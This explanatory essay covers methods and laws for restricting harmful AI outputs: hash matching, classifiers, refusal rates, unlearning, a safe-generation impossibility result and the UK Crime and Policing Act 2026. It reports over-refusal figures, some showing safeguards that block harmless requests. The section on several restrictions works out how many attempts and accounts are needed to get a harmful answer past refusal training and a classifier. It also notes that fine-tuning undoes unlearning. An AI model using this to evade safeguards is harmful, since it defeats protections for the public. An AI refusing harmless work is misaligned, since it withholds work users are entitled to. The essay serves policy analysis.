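A fingerprint, or hash, is a number that a program computes from a file. A website can compare the fingerprint of each upload with those of known illegal pictures and block any match. This check misses new pictures. A 256-bit fingerprint has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so the chance that an unrelated picture matches one of 10 million listed files is about 10⁻⁷⁰. Some fingerprints stay nearly the same when a person resizes or crops a picture, so they catch altered copies, but they still miss a picture of a new scene.

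British border officers use a list of this kind. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a police database holds millions of known child abuse images, and a scan checks a phone for them in about 15 seconds. The scan can't detect images that the police haven't added, so it misses each new picture from an image generator until someone finds and lists it. Lists are still useful after that, because people often share the same file many times.

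A classifier learns from labelled examples to estimate whether an item belongs to a category, such as violent pictures or instructions for making weapons. It can flag an item that nobody has seen before because it has learned features that many examples share. A generator can produce such an item for much the same reason. Classifiers also make mistakes, and the ones that Friedrich and colleagues compared gave very different figures for the same model's pictures.

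The main drawback of restricting outputs is that some harmless requests get blocked. In January 2025 Anthropic reported that its "constitutional classifiers", which check requests and answers for dangerous weapons information, raised the refusal rate on real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. A year later it reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for an improved version. For a service with 100 million requests a day, that is about 380,000 additional refusals a day with the first version and 50,000 refusals a day with the improved one, nearly all of them presumably of harmless requests.

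Even a very accurate classifier blocks more harmless requests than harmful ones when harmful ones are rare. Suppose a classifier screens 100 million requests a day, and one in 100,000 seeks dangerous help. If it catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest, it stops 950 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the blocked requests are harmful. A developer may accept blocking that many harmless requests to prevent help with weapons, but not to prevent mild insults.

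Refusal training also leads models to refuse some harmless requests, as Reflection AI's tests of Beam showed. Such tests often include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so their refusal rates aren't comparable with the share of ordinary requests that a model refuses.

A classifier that sees only the text can't judge harm that depends on facts outside it. The claim that a named teacher went to prison for theft reads the same whether it is true or false. To block only the false version, the classifier would need reliable information about the teacher, which the model lacked when it invented the claim. Similarly, an explanation of a software flaw reads the same whether the reader plans to repair the flaw or exploit it.

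### Several restrictions at once

Refusal training lowers the elicitation probability, r, but rarely to zero. The theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* implies that a suitable prompt can raise r again if the model still has a badly behaved component. A classifier further lowers the chance that a harmful answer reaches the user. If r is 1 in 1,000 and the classifier misses 5% of harmful answers, one gets through in every 20,000 attempts on average. A user then needs about 60,000 attempts for a 95% chance of success, compared with about 3,000 without the classifier.

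This assumes that the two restrictions fail independently, which is optimistic because the classifier may also miss an unusual phrasing that the model doesn't recognise as harmful.

Usage limits slow repeated attempts. At 100 requests a day, 60,000 attempts would take 600 days from one account but only six days from 100 accounts. How well the limit works therefore depends on whether the developer can stop one person from opening many accounts. A developer can also check users' identities and, for example, give full answers about dangerous viruses only to vetted biologists. This wrongly blocks fewer experts, but it doesn't protect against a vetted user who intends harm.

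Account limits and withheld weights protect against people who seek harmful outputs. These measures don't help someone who asks an honest question and gets a false answer on the first attempt, such as an invented court case or wrong medical advice.

### Removing examples and suppressing outputs

Developers and lawmakers often hope that unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or behaviour, can replace retraining on filtered data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that the word covers two different goals:

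- Removal eliminates the influence of particular training examples on the model's parameters.
- Suppression makes chosen content less likely to appear in the outputs that users see.

The standard way to remove an example from a model is to delete it from the training data and train a new model from scratch, because a developer can't look it up in the parameters and delete it as they could in a database. Some methods organise the original training so that only part of it has to be repeated, but they don't work on models whose developers didn't plan for this. Others adjust the existing parameters to approximate a retrained model. Researchers designed nearly all of these methods for programs that sort inputs into categories, and they don't transfer easily to models that generate text or pictures.

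Suppression usually takes far fewer resources than deletion. A developer can train the model further to avoid certain content, edit its parameters, add instructions to every prompt, or put a classifier between the model and the user. According to Bogen and colleagues, most methods that researchers call unlearning for generative models are forms of suppression, more like refusal training than deletion.

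Suppressing information in a model's outputs doesn't guarantee its removal, because the information may remain in the model's parameters and reappear under other conditions. A company that only suppresses a person's data might therefore fail to comply with a law that requires deletion.

Removal doesn't guarantee suppression either, because it applies only to things a developer can identify in the corpus. A scientific paper is one of these, but the general idea of how to make a toxic molecule is a pattern spread across many texts. Bogen and colleagues give several examples of outputs that could survive removal:

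- A model trained without a particular phone number has still seen others, so it may be able to produce that one.
- A model trained without copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still draw the character, perhaps from photographs of people in costume.
- A model trained without a person's records may still reveal something about their health, if a user supplies their address and other details and the model has learned from the records of similar people.

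The phone number is the weakest example because, as with the code to a stranger's phone, printing it reveals nothing unless the model also connects it to its owner. The health example is more serious because the model infers something unstated about a real person, partly from information in the prompt.

It is hard to decide what to remove from training data to stop a model from drawing Spiderman. Deleting only the copyrighted pictures may leave enough for the model to draw him. Deleting everything about comics, spiders, red and blue, and the human form would probably work, but it would also ruin the model for most other purposes. Bogen and colleagues similarly found that CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training data contained Mickey Mouse only in personal photographs, could still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. Because those photographs showed the character, this is an example of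 incomplete removal, not of a model inventing him from unrelated parts.

Another difficulty is that an output filter has to recognise Spiderman to block him. A developer who removes the character from the generator might therefore have to train the filter to detect him. The product as a whole would still contain information about the character, though this matters little for a closed service.

Bogen and colleagues also point out that neither removal nor suppression controls what people do with harmless outputs, and that both can unintentionally damage other knowledge. They conclude that lawmakers should expect reasonable efforts from developers rather than perfect results.

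A method can be useful without a guarantee. Rathi and Radford's filter lowered a model's scores on medical exams to close to chance, although nobody can prove that the model will never give a correct medical answer. For most purposes, a developer needs to know how much harder a method makes it to reach an output, and who still has the means to do so.

### What later unlearning experiments found

Experiments since 2024 have mostly confirmed that a model can seem to have lost knowledge it still contains. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking. Those articles contain little of the specialised biology that circuit breaking was meant to suppress, so the model had probably kept most of that knowledge.

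Test scores can also fail to show how easily a model regains knowledge. A developer who chose among Glarou and Jaggi's methods by medical scores alone would have picked unlearning, but it left the model almost as easy to retrain as filtering alone did.

Unlearning is more useful against people who can only prompt a model than against people who can fine-tune it. Circuit breaking, an unlearning method, limited how much capability worked examples in the prompt could restore in a password-locked model. It also made a filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* worse at using facts supplied in the prompt. Combining filtering with unlearning is therefore more promising for a closed-weight model than for an open-weight one, which users can fine-tune.

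### Safe generation in the limit

Showing a program examples of harmful text might seem enough to teach it to avoid all such text. Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that this fails in general. They extend the game from Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem, in which a program sees strings from a secret language and has to produce new ones:

1. The opponent secretly picks a true language K and a harmful language H from two lists that the program can consult. The two languages may overlap.
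2. At each step the opponent reveals a string with a label that shows whether it comes from K or H. Every string in both languages has to appear eventually.
3. The program outputs a new string that should belong to K but not to H. If K has only finitely many strings outside H, it should instead output a special symbol that means "nothing safe to produce". Nobody tells it whether it was right.

The program succeeds if all its outputs are right from some point on. One algorithm succeeds for every countable list without H, but no algorithm succeeds for every pair of lists once H is included. Anastasopoulos and colleagues show that safe generation is at least as hard as identifying a language from examples, which E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 to be impossible in general.

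They also prove that a program can't always identify the exact set of safe strings, even when it sees examples of harmful ones. In their proof, K is all whole numbers, including negatives. H contains zero, the positive even numbers and the negative numbers down to some unknown limit. Whenever the program names the right safe set, the opponent reveals the next negative number as harmful, which makes the answer wrong. If the program stops correcting its answer, the opponent reveals no more negative numbers, and the program stays wrong. If it keeps correcting its answer forever, every negative number turns out to be harmful, and the program has been wrong infinitely often.

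Generating safe numbers is still easy in this example, because the positive odd numbers are safe whatever the limit is. A program can produce only those.

A small change makes safe generation impossible. Let K be the positive whole numbers, and let H contain all the even ones plus either the odd numbers up to some limit or all the odd numbers. If there is a limit, the program must produce odd numbers above it. If there is no limit, no number is safe and the program must output the special symbol. Each time the program produces an odd number, the opponent can move the limit past it. The program therefore fails if it keeps producing odd numbers when there is no limit, or if it stops producing them when there is one.

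Safe generation is possible in at least two situations. One is when some infinite part of the language is safe in every case, as with the positive odd numbers. A developer who builds a program to confirm dentists' appointments can restrict it to a small set of sentences without identifying every harmful text. The other is when there are finitely many possible harmful languages and each leaves infinitely many safe strings. After enough examples, the smallest harmful language that fits them all is the right one. The program can then exclude it and use the original algorithm on what remains.

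The theorem has limited bearing on real models. It requires mistakes to stop completely, but a developer may accept one harmful answer in a billion. It also assumes that an opponent presents the examples in the least helpful order and that the program gets no feedback, whereas developers can have people judge the model's own outputs. A real model may also refuse when a safe answer exists. A model that refused everything would be safe but useless, so the theorem is about how hard it is to be both safe and useful.

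Anastasopoulos and colleagues don't regard their result as an argument against practical safety research, but it does explain why adding more harmful examples may not be enough. The examples identify particular harmful texts without establishing a general boundary between harmful and harmless ones, so an unseen text could be either.

### The UK's ban on certain image generators

Most laws on harmful content apply to a particular picture or statement. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also applies to tools that make illegal pictures. It became law on 29 April 2026, though, as the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains, only some of its provisions came into force on 29 June. The Act creates two offences for image generators:

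- Child sexual abuse images: it will be a crime to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating such images, or to possess or supply one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. This offence was not yet in force in July 2026.
- Fake intimate images: it is a crime to make, adapt or supply a "thing" for use as a generator of such images. The maximum sentence is three years. This offence has been in force since 29 June 2026 and doesn't cover possession alone.

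In both cases a "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, which would seem to include a model's weights.

Both offences depend on whether someone made, adapted or supplied a model to produce illegal pictures, not simply on whether the model can produce them. For fake intimate images, the test under the Act is what a reasonable person would conclude after considering all the circumstances. Defendants can also avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool to make such images without consent. According to the government's factsheet, the offence on child abuse images targets offenders who optimise models to produce such images, not AI developers in general.

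A ban on the mere capacity to produce illegal pictures would be far broader. Friedrich and colleagues' image generator produced unsafe pictures even though its training data contained none that the filter had labelled unsafe. If the possibility of producing an illegal picture were enough for a conviction, nearly every general image generator could be illegal, including those whose developers had tried hardest to prevent misuse.

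The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (October 2026) gives police guidance on the offence covering tools that generate fake intimate images, which it associates with "nudification tools". The guidance is non-statutory, so the courts will have to decide what counts as a reasonable step in cases involving a general-purpose model.

### Permission to test

A developer can't prove that its safeguards work without testing them, but producing an illegal image in a test can be a crime. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that the law blocked companies from testing whether their models could make child abuse material, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or exposed them to serious legal risk if they ran such tests.

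The Act lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence, but it doesn't permit such tests outright. The regulations can set conditions, fees, and fines for testers who break the rules. The Secretary of State has had this power since 29 June 2026, but a company needs both the regulations and an authorisation before it can rely on the defence.

The power covers a list of offences that includes creating a fake intimate image and possessing a generator of child abuse images. The list leaves out the new offence of making or supplying a generator of fake intimate images. A tester who only prompts another company's tool probably doesn't commit that offence. A tester who fine-tunes a model to measure how easily it becomes such a generator might commit it, and would need another defence, such as having acted to prevent or investigate crime. The Secretary of State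 can add offences to the list.

Authorised testing could also show which harmless substitutes are reliable. Testers could measure r for both the forbidden picture and its substitute, and check whether the substitute's value predicts the picture's. Researchers without authorisation could then use the reliable substitutes.

### Rules for services and for publication

The Act also lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act 2023 to place duties on any internet service that can generate content with AI. These duties could cover both illegal outputs and the design of the service. By 31 December 2026, ministers must present either draft regulations or a progress report. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reports that platforms have 48 hours after a valid report to remove intimate images shared without consent.

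In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 has a similar 48-hour rule. It criminalises publishing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic fakes, but not building or supplying a generator. Someone who sells a nudification app without publishing any pictures could therefore commit an offence under the UK Act but not under the American one. Publishing a fake picture can break the American law whichever tool was used to make it, including a general-purpose one.

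### Whether to restrict capacity or only use

Supporters of restricting capacity can argue that laws against particular outputs come too late. A generator can produce any number of new pictures, and none is on a fingerprint list when it first appears. Making a picture may already wrong the person in it, and removing it 48 hours after a report doesn't prevent that harm. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) also describes how anonymity, reliance on platforms' data and national borders hinder prosecutions of users. Acting against one supplier could stop thousands of users at once.

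The case for restriction is especially strong for tools with almost no lawful use. The factsheet describes an anonymous webpage linking to models optimised to produce the likenesses of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. Honest users would lose nothing if those models were banned. A supporter of the ban quoted by PoliticsHome says real abuse can also go undetected in the mass of generated material, so the harm extends to children who don't appear in any generated picture.

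Dangerous knowledge can also justify restricting what a model is able to do. Punishing an attack with a biological weapon can't undo the harm. And if filtering a small amount of specialised biology out of the training data leaves a model's other skills intact, as it did in *Deep Ignorance*, few users lose anything.

The case for restricting only how people use models is that models generalise, applying the same abilities to new tasks, both harmless and harmful. People can use a model that puts a face in a new scene for satire and film-making as well as abuse, and a model has to be able to find a flaw in a program to repair it. Bogen and colleagues compare generative models with personal computers, which people can use to commit fraud or to write a musical. A developer who removed every ability that could contribute to a harmful output would remove most of what makes the model useful.

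No test can establish that a general model lacks a capacity. If a rule banned the capacity itself, developers could not prove that they had complied, and the rule would favour those who tested least, since they would find the fewest violations. A rule about use covers things that courts can examine, such as whether someone published a fake picture of a person without their agreement. It also leaves researchers and artists free to use the same tool for other purposes.

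Punishing misuse instead of restricting a model's capacity is hardest to justify where a single use can do irreparable damage or where the police can't find the user. Restrictions on capacity make the least sense where a harmful output needs only common parts, because removing those parts would block the most legitimate uses and prevent the least harm. Tools optimised for abuse and specialised weapons knowledge are therefore better targets for such restrictions than the general ability to draw people or write programs.

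The UK's approach avoids part of this conflict by focusing on a tool's purpose and its maker's precautions. It is harder to apply to an open-weight model, because a developer may take every reasonable step before release and someone else may still fine-tune the model for abuse within an hour. Courts can punish the person who adapts the model and anyone who supplies the result, but they can't recall copies that have already been distributed.
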